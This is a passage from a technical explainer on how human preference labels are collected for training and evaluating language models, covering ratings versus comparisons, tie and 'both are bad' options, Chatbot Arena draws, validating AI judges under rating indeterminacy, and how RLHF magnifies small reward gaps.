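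Smyth and colleagues also added a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of the yes-or-no questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, some should have moved from "yes" to the new option. The new option drew no answers away from "yes" on either question, and on one it drew mostly from "no".

For annotation, this favors asking about each answer separately over giving annotators a list with boxes to tick. A blank box could mean that the annotator rejects the answer, is undecided or never read it. The evidence against acquiescence is narrower, since it comes from two questions about college life. An annotator judging a fluent, confident answer on an unfamiliar subject may be more inclined to say yes than a student asked whether she follows a sports team.

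### Bunching at the top of the scale

Numerical ratings can bunch together. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of answers scored above 4 out of 7, and people often gave a 7. Bunched ratings distinguish less between answers, and the ratings in this data produced more ties than the comparisons did (41% against 31%). But annotators in the Birmingham study by Dsouza and Kovatchev used the whole scale fairly evenly.

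How often people accept answers also affects agreement statistics. Suppose two people give the same acceptability rating to 84% of answers. If each accepts half of the answers, chance would produce 50% agreement, and ordinary kappa is (84 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.68. If each accepts 90%, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is (84 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.11. In the second case, the raters may be careless, or they may have seen mostly good answers that gave them little to disagree about. A low kappa doesn't show which, so a study should also report how often people accepted answers.

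The best-known evidence against ratings comes from research on values. Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, examined surveys about the qualities people want in children, where ratings and rankings had produced different correlations. They suspected that some respondents avoided hard choices by rating every quality as highly and equally desirable. When they excluded these respondents, the results from ratings looked much like those from rankings, and they concluded that ranking might be the better method.

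But a person may give everything the same high rating because she values all the qualities equally, not to avoid a choice. Mei likewise accepts all three answers. Removing such people also leaves a sample in which everyone makes distinctions, as a ranking requires, so it is not surprising that the two methods then gave similar results.

Rankings also create negative correlations between items, because moving one up has to push another down. If people ranked three qualities at random, the ranks of any two would have a correlation of −0.5. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that people who value one quality care less about the others. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) disagreed with Krosnick and Alwin, arguing in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are more valid than rankings.

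The dispute matters less when the aim is only to find which options people like most on average. *The measurement of values in surveys*, by Alwin and Krosnick, compared ratings and rankings of values in a 1980 national survey of Americans. The two methods put the values in a similar order overall but gave different results on how individuals differed. If the same holds for model answers, either format could identify the most popular answer, but the two might give different results on which annotators have similar tastes.

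### More raters, or a threshold for each person

Averaging over more people reduces both random error and the effect of who happens to be strict. Broukhim and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers. It was only 0.24 for one person's rating of a written answer but 0.74 for the average of about nine. A standard formula links the two. If r is the reliability of one rating, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

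k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.24, the average of three raters' scores would have a reliability of about 0.49, and the average of twenty about 0.86. A study with three raters per answer, such as the Malaysian one, would be much closer to 0.49 if its ratings were about as noisy as these.

Averaging can't remove a bias that most raters share. Participants in this study gave longer answers higher ratings and slightly favored whichever answer came second. Randomizing the order addresses the order bias, but adding more raters would only make the length-biased ratings look more certain.

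Hiring more people is expensive, so a developer could instead estimate each person's acceptance threshold and adjust for it. *Rating the Raters* applies a framework of this kind, Rasch measurement, which separates a rater's severity from the quality of what she is rating. Applied to acceptability, it means giving each person her own threshold in the formula from earlier:

P(person i accepts A) = sigmoid(a − tᵢ)

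To estimate the thresholds, the developer has everyone judge some of the same answers. Suppose Mei accepts 80% of a shared set of similar answers and Divya accepts 40%. If the developer sets the score of these answers to 0, Mei's threshold is about −1.4 and Divya's about 0.4. A better answer with a score of 1 would then have a 92% chance of acceptance from Mei but only 64% from Divya. Without an adjustment for thresholds, the answer would look much better if Mei judged it than if Divya did. The adjustment treats Divya's acceptance as stronger evidence of quality than Mei's.

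The shared set is essential because if Mei and Divya judged entirely different answers, Mei's higher acceptance rate might only mean that she saw better ones. The developer should also keep the unadjusted ratings, since they show how many people an answer would satisfy.

A threshold can't make ratings useful if the annotator accepts everything, because her answers contain no information about quality. Developers can detect this by including answers that are clearly bad. Broukhim and colleagues began each session with a choice between a coherent answer and a nonsensical one, and excluded the 12 of 106 participants who failed. To check acceptability ratings in a similar way, developers could show each annotator a nonsensical answer by itself and see whether she rejects it.

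One threshold per person may also be too simple. *Rating the Raters*, which studied both people and language models as raters, found that differences in severity varied from question to question. An annotator may be strict about historical dates and lenient about poems, so an adjustment based on one subject could make her ratings of another less accurate. The shared answers would have to cover each kind of prompt where the developer wants to use her threshold.

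## Do ties and "both are bad" solve the problem?

A tie button helps with the earlier puzzle of 100 people who split 50–50 between two answers. Rival camps will still cast 50 votes for each answer, but people with no preference can all press "tie" instead of picking at random. A developer who sees 100 ties therefore knows that the group isn't divided into camps, but not whether everyone is content with both answers or neither.

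### Two formulas for ties

The standard formulas for ties don't separate those two cases either. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, propose training reward models with a formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds one number, θ, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + θ × exp(b))

P(B beats A) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + θ × exp(a))

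The rest of the probability goes to a tie. If θ is 1, there are no ties and the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry. A larger θ makes ties more likely. The first line equals sigmoid(a − b − log θ), so an answer needs a lead of log θ, or 0.69 when θ = 2, to have an even chance of winning.

Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970, with a tie parameter ν:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + ν × exp((a + b)/2))

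P(tie) = ν × exp((a + b)/2) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + ν × exp((a + b)/2))

When the scores are equal and ν is 1, the three terms in the denominator are equal, so a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one in three. This holds for two excellent answers with scores of 5 and for two useless ones with scores of −5. A constant added to both scores cancels out of both formulas, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model.

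Both pairs of dates in the earlier example, "1957" and "1963" for Malaysia and the two wrong dates for Singapore, have a gap of 0.5, so both have the same chances:

| | Higher-scoring answer wins | Tie | Lower-scoring answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 45% | 32% | 23% |

The formulas do matter when a developer drops ties, as the InstructGPT team did, or counts each tie as half a win for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did. The table shows the gap a Bradley–Terry model would then learn from unlimited data when the true gap is 0.5.

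| | If annotators follow Davidson | If annotators follow Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Count ties as half a win each | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's formula, because the ratio of A's wins to B's is still exp(a) / exp(b). Under the Rao–Kupper formula, dropping them exaggerates the gap between a and b. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer shrinks the gap under both formulas, but it keeps the information that the annotators saw little difference.

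Neither formula fits well when annotators split into camps that strongly prefer different answers. With a single tie parameter for all prompts, any two answers with equal scores should tie at the same rate. But if half the annotators love A and half love B on one prompt, the scores will be equal and there will be hardly any ties. The developer would have to give each prompt its own tie parameter to fit both that prompt and one where nobody has a preference.

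### Instructions change what a tie means

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of language models in Indian languages, told annotators to choose "both are equal" when both answers were garbage. A high share of "equal" labels could therefore mean that both models were good or that both were bad.

A label for bad pairs doesn't help if it also covers pairs the annotator couldn't judge. One annotation guide from 2026 merges "both bad" with "cannot judge". Suppose annotators give that label to 20% of pairs of answers about Malaysian constitutional law. The model may need better training on the subject, or the project may need annotators who know some law, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

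Graded comparisons can have the same problem at their midpoint. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which zero means either that the annotator finds the answers about equal or that they are unsure which is better.

### Votes in a public arena

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the public website of the same name, which evaluates models by human preference. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models, then vote for either answer or press one of two other buttons, "tie" or "both are bad". Unlike an ordinary tie, "both are bad" records that neither answer was good enough.

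The ranking doesn't distinguish between a tie and "both are bad". *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculation in which the only outcomes are a win, a loss and a draw. The site's version of Bradley–Terry counts a draw as both a win and a loss, which brings the two models' ratings closer together.

The effect is easiest to see in Elo, the rating system from chess. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If one vote can change a rating by at most 10 points, a draw changes the stronger model's rating by 10 × (0.5 − 0.76), or −2.6 points, and the weaker model gains 2.6. This happens even if the visitor pressed "both are bad", so the weaker model's rating rises after a bad answer. If the two models had started with equal ratings, the vote would have changed neither.

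Tang and colleagues studied about 160,000 votes from three data sets, on text, web search and images, and found that roughly 30–40% of the votes in each were draws. They counted both "tie" and "both are bad" as draws, so these figures don't show how many voters were happy with both answers.

The researchers suspected that a draw reveals more about the question than about the models. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris. To test this, they went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this once with updates after every vote and once without updates after draws. Both runs still had to predict the draws.

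Skipping the updates made the predictions slightly better. With Bradley–Terry ratings, accuracy on the web search data rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Averaged over the data sets, the relative gain was 1.1% for Bradley–Terry and ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. The easiest questions were 1.37 times as likely to end in a draw, and the least subjective ones 1.35 times. Highly subjective questions produced fewer draws, as one would expect if people had real but differing tastes. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were 4–11% less likely among the most unequal pairs.

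They conclude that draws largely don't indicate equal ability. The evidence from the ratings is weaker than it looks, though, because Davidson's formula also predicts that the chance of a tie changes little with the rating gap. With ν = 1, it falls only from 33% for equal models to 30% for models 200 points apart, a drop of about a tenth. A small drop among the most unequal pairs is therefore compatible with the usual view that closer models draw more often.

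Counting both kinds of vote as draws could also hide an effect of question difficulty. Suppose "tie" votes fall from 30% on easy questions to 15% on hard ones, while "both are bad" votes rise from 5% to 20%. Draws would make up 35% of votes in both cases, so difficulty would seem to have no effect.

Even if Tang and colleagues are right about rankings, their result isn't a reason to drop ties when training a reward model. A reward model scores answers, and a tie on a question about the capital of France is good evidence that the two answers deserve similar scores, though it is poor evidence that the two models are equally capable.

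### Training on tied pairs

Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that data without ties makes reward models underestimate the gaps between answers. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper formula and choose at random when they have to break a tie. A reward model would then estimate a true gap of 0.5 as 0.45 with θ = 2, and as 0.28 with θ = 5.

The self-driving car experiment is a reason to doubt the second assumption, because people who had to choose between men and women didn't choose at random. If annotators also tend to break ties the same way, a forced choice will exaggerate the gap instead of shrinking it.

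In a simulation where they knew the true scores, Liu, Ge and Zhu found that a model trained with the tie formula estimated the gaps more accurately, with an average error 0.02 smaller at θ = 2 and 0.04 smaller at θ = 10. They then tried to correct for missing ties in an Anthropic data set of forced choices. With θ = 5, the correction raised a very small language model's accuracy at predicting human choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one AI judge, and in 53.7% according to another.

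It isn't clear why the correction helped, because the published algorithm seems to work in the wrong direction. It enlarges the model's gap before calculating the penalty, which is smallest when the enlarged gap matches the one in the data. If the true gap is 0.5 and random tie-breaking has shrunk it to 0.28, the model would learn a gap of about 0.16, which is even further from the truth. The gains may therefore come from some other effect of changing the penalty.

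Liu, Ge and Zhu needed tied pairs to test ties directly, but few human preference data sets include them, so they had two language models look for ties in the Anthropic data. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. Ties were far rarer in both cases than draws are in the arena. Qwen2 also labeled about four times as many ties as Llama 3, so the two models clearly applied different standards.

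The whole data set had so few ties that the tie formula would have made little difference, so the researchers built smaller data sets with a higher share of ties. The formula's advantage over ordinary training grew with that share and was clearest when every pair was a tie. But in that case ordinary training has to treat one answer in every pair as the winner, even though the labeler saw no difference between them. Outperforming it there is easy, and is little evidence of how well the formula works when ties are a minority.

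Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use a simpler method. They give a win for A the value 1, a win for B the value 0 and a tie the value 0.5, which is the same as counting half a win for each answer. For a tie, the penalty is

−½ log sigmoid(a − b) − ½ log sigmoid(b − a)

If a tie is counted as half a win for each answer, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.81 when they are 1 apart and 1.13 when they are 2 apart. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so training on a tie pulls them together without raising or lowering their average.

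Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce the risk of fitting noise, provided that the average label equals the share of people who prefer answer A. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With only two labels, 80% of annotations are 1 and the rest are 0. With a tie option, 60% could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5, which also averages 0.8. The label variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so the same number of annotations gives a more precise estimate.

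They also found that replacing some decided pairs with ties improved reward models, even with the total number of pairs held constant. But the labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model's scores rather than from people. Human annotators may also choose "tie" because they are tired or don't understand the question, so the experiments can't show how much of the benefit would remain with human ties.

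### Splitting a tie between two qualities

Two answers may tie because each is better in a different way. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for image editing, where people ask a model to change a picture. Trained annotators gave each edited image two ratings from 1 to 4, one for how well it followed the instruction and one for visual quality.

Suppose one image gets a 4 for following the instruction and a 2 for visual quality, while another gets a 2 and a 4, so the two tie overall. Wu and colleagues put this pair into the training data twice, once with each image as the winner. They do this only when the tied images have opposite strengths.

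For a reward model with one score per answer, the penalties for one win on each side add up to exactly twice the penalty for a half-win label, so recording a tie this way only makes the pair count double. EditReward estimates two scores per image, but its ranking method combines them before comparing the images. The training signal then includes a win for each image but not which quality each one won on.

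Wu and colleagues report a smoother training curve and more consistent gains on validation data with this method, but their main experiments don't isolate its effect on accuracy. Training raised one underlying model's accuracy from 40.5% to 64.0% on GenAI-Bench, a test of agreement with human preferences, but that gain came from the whole procedure and its 200,000 pairs.

Turning the ratings into pairs also discards how good the images are. A pair of images both rated 4 on each quality would become a tie, and so would a pair both rated 1 on each.

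### A test where ties made no consistent difference

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, directly compared training with and without ties. They used comparisons to train models that predict what will happen next in small games. Instead of a human annotator, a program that knew the rules chose the more accurate of two predictions. When both were equally accurate, the researchers either left the pair out or gave it a label of 0.5.

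They tried this with pairs from random situations and with pairs from situations where the model was most uncertain. The table gives the average prediction error over five runs, so lower is better.

| Game | Situations | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Random | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze | Most uncertain | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | Random | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding tiles | Most uncertain | 1.32 | 1.27 |
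| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Random | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Most uncertain | 0.078 | 0.085 |

Including ties reduced the error in three cases, increased it in two and left it unchanged in one. The biggest difference was a 25% reduction in Sokoban with random situations, but even there the confidence intervals overlap.

Many of these ties may have had no effect because each move in these three games has only one correct result, which makes any two perfect predictions for the same move identical. The model already assigns them the same probability, so a tie label can't teach it anything. Two good answers to a question are rarely identical, so ties between them could matter more. The experiment is a warning that ties don't automatically improve training, but it is weak evidence about ties from people.

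### Graded comparisons

Developers who collect graded comparisons have often discarded some of the grades. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four grades, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", then merged the top two and discarded the others. This removed the near-ties from the training data.

Developers who keep the grades have to convert them into numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three methods:

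- For Llama 2, one experiment required the winner's score to be ahead by an extra 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the grade.
- Another method makes a strong preference count up to three times as much as a weak one.
- A third method treats each grade as a probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest.

All these numbers are somewhat arbitrary. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest giving annotators a definition, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. The public summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* instead uses 60% as its example. The choice matters a lot, because 75% is a gap of 1.10 in the Bradley–Terry model and 60% is a gap of 0.41. Such a definition also asks annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. An annotator who loves answer A but expects other people to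 be evenly divided would have to mark a tie.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the model learn the cut-offs from the data. Their method, ordinal regression, divides the possible gaps between two scores into intervals, one for each grade. The interval around zero is for answers that are about equal. With a single cut-off on each side of zero, at log θ and −log θ, this gives the Rao–Kupper formula. The cut-offs measure how far apart two answers must be for annotators to call one better, not how good an answer must be to be acceptable.

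The researchers trained three language models on two data sets with seven grades and tested them on two benchmarks, which gave twelve combinations. The best version of their method had the highest overall score in seven of them. On average, it scored about 2 points higher than each of the first two methods in the list and 4 points higher than the third. Compared with the best of the three in each combination, it led by only 0.2 points on average, with results ranging from 4 points behind to 4 points ahead.

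Its predictions of the grades themselves improved more. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best figures for models trained with the older methods, with cut-offs fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that, when their model ranks two answers wrongly, the average gap between the scores is 87% smaller than for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This could be a real improvement, but it may also reflect the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would make its errors look ten times as severe without changing any ranking. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale.

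Another test moved labels up or down by one grade, which can turn a tie into a slight preference. Even with every label moved, accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The exact boundary between a tie and a slight preference doesn't seem to matter much, at least for ranking answers.

### What each set of labels can separate

The table shows what an annotator with no clear favorite would record in four situations. In the "equal" column, she sees no difference between the answers but hasn't considered whether they are good enough.

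| Labels besides "A" and "B" | Both good | Both bad | Equal | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A or B | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie or a guess |
| Tie, unable to compare | Tie | Tie | Tie | Unable to compare |
| Tie, both are bad | Tie | Both are bad | Tie | Tie or a guess |
| Grades, with zero for "equal or unsure" | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Both good, both bad, cannot tell | Both good | Both bad | Needs to judge quality first | Cannot tell |

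The arena's buttons let people mark pairs in which both answers are bad, while the options in the 2017 robot study let them mark pairs they couldn't compare. The last row has separate labels for good pairs, bad pairs and pairs the annotator can't judge, but no label for equality. Someone who presses "both good" may still like one answer slightly better. Adding a "tie" button wouldn't solve this, because two equally good answers would then fit two labels.

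Annotators also have to choose between these labels and "A" or "B", so someone who finds both answers excellent but slightly prefers A can report only one of those opinions. In the arena data, 60–70% of votes are for A or B, and none of those votes shows whether the chosen answer was good.

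## What goes wrong when AI judges are checked against forced choices?

People are too slow and expensive to rate every answer a developer wants rated, so language models now do much of this work. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) call using these AI judges standard practice in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They also found that taking the average over all the ratings a judge might give works better than taking its single most likely rating.

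Some developers use a judge without comparing it to human ratings. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) points out that this ignores any uncertainty about how good the judge is. More careful developers have several people label a sample of answers, reduce the labels for each answer to one "gold label", usually by majority vote, and count how often the judge gives the same label. But gold labels can also be uncertain. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which compares many ways to set up a judge, acknowledges measurement uncertainty in its own human labels because the annotators did not fully agree.

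Annotators may disagree with each other, but a single careful annotator may also think that two labels both fit when the task lets her report only one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this restriction can lead developers to pick the wrong AI judge.

### When two labels fit the same answer

Suppose annotators have to label the sentence "You lot are always late" as toxic or not toxic. Without the rest of the conversation, they can't tell whether it is a joke between friends or an insult to an ethnic group. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), a workshop paper, calls this ambiguity and distinguishes it from vagueness, which arises when the instructions don't define a concept well enough. For example, an annotator may know that the sentence is a joke about an ethnic group but not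 whether a mild stereotype counts as toxic.

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where an annotator could reasonably consider more than one label correct. If the labels are "toxic" and "not toxic", the annotator's response set can contain either label or both.

The forced choice here is between labels for one answer, not between two answers, so acceptability ratings don't avoid it.

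### From a view to a label

Guerdan and colleagues divide the path from an annotator's view to her label into three parts:

1. Each annotator has a stable response set, which contains the labels she would consistently endorse if she did the task carefully.
2. She may report a different set by mistake, for example because she overlooked the insulting reading of the sentence.
3. If the set she would report contains two labels, she has to pick one of them.

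They write this as O = F(Eθ). Here θ lists the share of people who hold each stable response set, E contains the probabilities of each mistake, F contains the probabilities of picking each label from each set, and O is the resulting share of forced choices for each label. Without mistakes, and with only two labels, the formula becomes

share who pick "toxic" = share who find only "toxic" reasonable + f × share who find both reasonable

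where f is the chance that someone who finds both labels reasonable picks "toxic".

Suppose 30% of people accept only "toxic" as a reasonable label for the sentence above, 30% accept only "not toxic", and 40% accept either. People in the last group give the speaker the benefit of the doubt and pick "toxic" only 20% of the time. A developer puts the same question to two AI judges many times. Judge J accepts only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both in the same proportions as people, but when it accepts both, it picks "toxic" 90% of the time. Judge K never accepts both labels.

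| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Forced choice: "toxic" | "Toxic" is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 38% | 70% |
| Judge J | 30% | 30% | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Judge K | 38% | 62% | 0% | 38% | 38% |

The gold label is "not toxic", by 62% to 38%. Judge J's usual label is "toxic", so it fails on this sentence even though its response sets match people's exactly. Judge K passes, and it looks even better when we compare the full percentages instead of the most common label, because its forced choices match people's exactly.

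Suppose a website wants to hide any sentence that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. J would correctly hide this sentence, but K would leave it up. A developer who had checked both judges against forced choices would have picked K.

Collecting more forced choices would not expose the mistake. Even if the developer knew that people in the "either" group pick "toxic" 20% of the time, a result of 38% would be consistent with anywhere from 38% to 100% of people finding "toxic" reasonable. The share would be 38% if nobody found both labels reasonable, and 100% if everyone who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when annotators make no mistakes, forced choices can determine the response sets only if the task has a separate option for every response set an annotator might have.

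Mistakes can distort response sets more than they distort forced choices. Suppose one in five people in the "either" group overlook the insulting reading. The share who report that "toxic" is reasonable drops from 70% to 62%, but forced choices of "toxic" drop only from 38% to 36.4%, because most of those who overlook it would have picked "not toxic" anyway.

According to Guerdan's code repository for the project, even hasty, error-prone response sets rank judges reliably, because the errors are all on the human side. That can't be true of every kind of error. In this example, a judge that included "toxic" in 62% of its response sets would appear perfect, while J, which matches what people think on reflection, would appear worse.

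### Choosing a judge for a job

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with real models, using 11 existing rating tasks on properties such as toxicity, relevance, factual consistency and fluency. Every item had at least three human ratings. They used nine commercial models as judges, gave each model a forced-choice prompt and a response-set prompt, and sampled its replies ten times per item to estimate how often it gave each reply.

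They then asked how well a judge chosen for its agreement with people would do two practical jobs. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to suppress, and it is scored on decision consistency, the share of outputs on which the judge and the human raters lead to the same decision. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates how many of a model's outputs have some property, such as toxicity, and it is scored on the difference between its estimate and the human one.

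A judge can accurately estimate how many outputs people would flag but be poor at identifying which ones. Suppose people would flag 30 of 100 outputs, and the judge also flags 30, but only 20 of them are the same. Its prevalence estimate is exactly right, but it makes the wrong decision on 20 outputs, flagging 10 that people wouldn't and missing 10 that they would.

Both jobs need a cutoff, such as flagging an output if at least half of people find "toxic" reasonable. The researchers tried a range of cutoffs and compared several ways of measuring agreement:

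- Hit rate is how often the judge's most common label matches the majority's. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also use one label per item, but correct for chance.
- Measures such as KL divergence compare the full distributions of forced choices, so a 51–49 split doesn't count the same as a unanimous verdict.
- The measure they propose uses response sets. For each label, it takes the share of people who find the label reasonable, subtracts the judge's share and squares the difference.

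In the example above, J scores a perfect 0 on the last measure. K scores 0.109, which is 0.32² for "toxic" plus 0.08² for "not toxic".

In the worst case, judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The figure was 34% in an early version of the paper, which tested five models on toxicity ratings from the Civil Comments data set.

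Prevalence estimates could worsen about as much. In a task on the fluency of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent, but choosing the judge by one version of KL divergence meant using GPT-3.5 Turbo. That choice added 0.28 to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly estimated that 60% of summaries were fluent, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have estimated either 32% or 88%.

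The problem did not appear everywhere. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge ranked first by Cohen's kappa and by the prevalence measure. In an example from the code repository, however, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth by forced-choice agreement. These models are now old, so which one won matters less than how often the measures disagreed.

### Where the human response sets came from

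The AI judges' response sets came from their actual replies to prompts. The existing human data sets contained only forced choices, so the researchers reconstructed the human response sets, that is, the labels people might have chosen if they could have picked several.

The reconstruction depends on one number, β, the chance that someone who picked the negative label would also have found the positive one reasonable. In the example, 62% of people picked "not toxic", and 32% of all people did so although they would have accepted either label. So β is 32/62, or 0.52. The share who find "toxic" reasonable is then

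0.38 + 0.52 × 0.62 = 0.70

The human β was unknown for all 11 tasks, so the researchers estimated β for the AI judges, whose replies they had in both formats, and tried human values across the same range. For the fluency task, the judges' values ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

Guerdan and colleagues take this spread as a sign that judges differ in how they pick a label when several fit. That may be part of the reason, but β also rises when a judge accepts both labels more often. If J had accepted both labels 60% of the time instead of 40%, with the rest split evenly, its β would have risen from 0.12 to 0.23 without any change in how it picks. The estimates do show that a judge's forced choices poorly predict its response sets.

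More seriously, the researchers used the same β for every item in a task. With β at 0.3, the formula implies that 30% of people could reasonably call a sentence toxic even if every annotator labeled it "not toxic". That is believable for "You lot are always late" but not for "The library opens at nine". Real response sets would presumably show a lot of hidden disagreement on borderline items and almost none on obvious ones.

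With only two labels, a constant β also has the same effect as moving the cutoff. Suppose the rule is to flag a sentence if at least half of people find "toxic" reasonable. With β at 0, at least half of the forced choices have to be "toxic". With β at 0.3, 29% is enough, since 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.71 is just over 0.5. If a sentence has three annotators, one vote for "toxic" is then enough, instead of two. With β at 0.5, the rule would flag every sentence, even those that nobody called toxic. So the experiment partly measures what happens when a developer picks a judge under a two-vote rule and then uses it under a one-vote rule.

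The test also favors response sets to some extent, because the researchers used the same reconstructed sets to decide which judge had performed well. A developer who prompts the judge for a single label, and wants to predict the single label people would give, has good reason to check forced choices against forced choices. In the fluency result, for example, the researchers set β to 0 for people, which means that people's forced choices left nothing out. The error came from comparing the judges' forced choices with people's and then using the judges' response sets. A developer could have avoided it by checking the judge in the format they planned to use.

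Two judges with identical forced choices can still have very different response sets, as the mathematics shows, but the 31% depends on assumptions about people that the study couldn't check. Measures that use one label per item led to poor choices of judge even when β was small. The best forced-choice measure, a version of KL divergence, did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. If people's real β values are lower than that, most developers could keep their forced-choice data and change only the measure. The self-driving car experiment suggests that people who see no reason to favor one side still don't choose at random, but it can't be used to estimate β for toxicity or fluency.

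### "Maybe" and other remedies

Guerdan and colleagues' simplest recommendation is to add the "maybe" option described earlier, only for annotators who find both labels reasonable. In the example, people and judge J would then both answer "toxic" 30% of the time, "not toxic" 30% and "maybe" 40%, and J's apparent failure would disappear. K, which never gives "maybe", would no longer look perfect. For comparisons between two answers, they recommend a clearly defined tie option.

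Adding a "maybe" option needs no extra computing, and Guerdan and colleagues find that it can reduce the number of ratings needed per item. It requires new human ratings if the old ones had no such option. It works less well with longer scales. An annotator who rates fluency from 1 to 5 could have any of 31 response sets, and one "maybe" can't distinguish "3 or 4" from "1 or 2".

In such cases, the advice is to ask annotators for every label they find reasonable and to use the squared-difference measure. According to the paper, this may take more mental effort and therefore cost more. According to the code repository, annotators might save time on simple yes-or-no tasks because they would no longer agonize over a single label, but this needs more research. The effect probably also depends on how annotators are paid, since someone paid per item could tick both labels to save time, just as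 they could click "I cannot tell".

A developer who already has a large set of forced choices could collect about 100 extra ratings, the number suggested in the code repository, in which people answer in both formats. In the example population, about 62 of those 100 people would pick "not toxic", which would give an estimate of β with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The estimated share who find "toxic" reasonable would then be 70%, plus or minus about 8 points. That is easily precise enough to tell J from K, but not to separate two judges at 68% and 72%.

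In the experiments, this method did almost as well as having all the response sets. But the 100 pairs had to come from the same reconstruction as everything else, because there were no human response sets. With real annotators, 100 pairs might not be enough if β varies from item to item, because the developer would need separate estimates for obvious and borderline cases. People's first answer may also influence their second. Someone who has just picked "not toxic" may be reluctant to add that "toxic" would have been reasonable too.

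A developer who can't collect new ratings can still repeat the comparison with several values of β. If the same judge wins every time, the missing response sets don't affect the choice. If the winner changes, Guerdan and colleagues recommend measures that compare full distributions, but they are inconsistent about which one to use. In an earlier version of the paper, they favor KL divergence, in the direction that penalizes a judge for rarely giving a label that people often give. In the code repository, they favor Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that treats the two distributions equally.

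Developers who use response sets also have to choose a cutoff and the label it applies to. In the example, 70% of people find "toxic" a reasonable label for the sentence, and 70% find "not toxic" reasonable. A website would hide the sentence if its rule were to hide whatever at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, but would keep it if its rule were to keep whatever at least half could reasonably call not toxic. Guerdan and colleagues describe the cutoff as a policy decision, and the choice of label is one too.

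## Can a reward model learn that several answers are acceptable?

If a prompt has several acceptable answers, a reward model should give them nearly equal scores. How close the scores must be depends on the last step of RLHF, which can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the language model gives each answer.

### How a small gap removes an answer

The best possible outcome of RLHF's last step follows a simple formula:

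new probability = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Z makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 100%. Since Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's.

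In the earlier example, "1957" and "1963" had scores of 2 and 1.5 as dates for Malaysia's independence. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favor of "1957" by exp(5), or about 148. A model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving "1963" about once for every 148 times it gave "1957". If the scores were equal, training would not change the odds.

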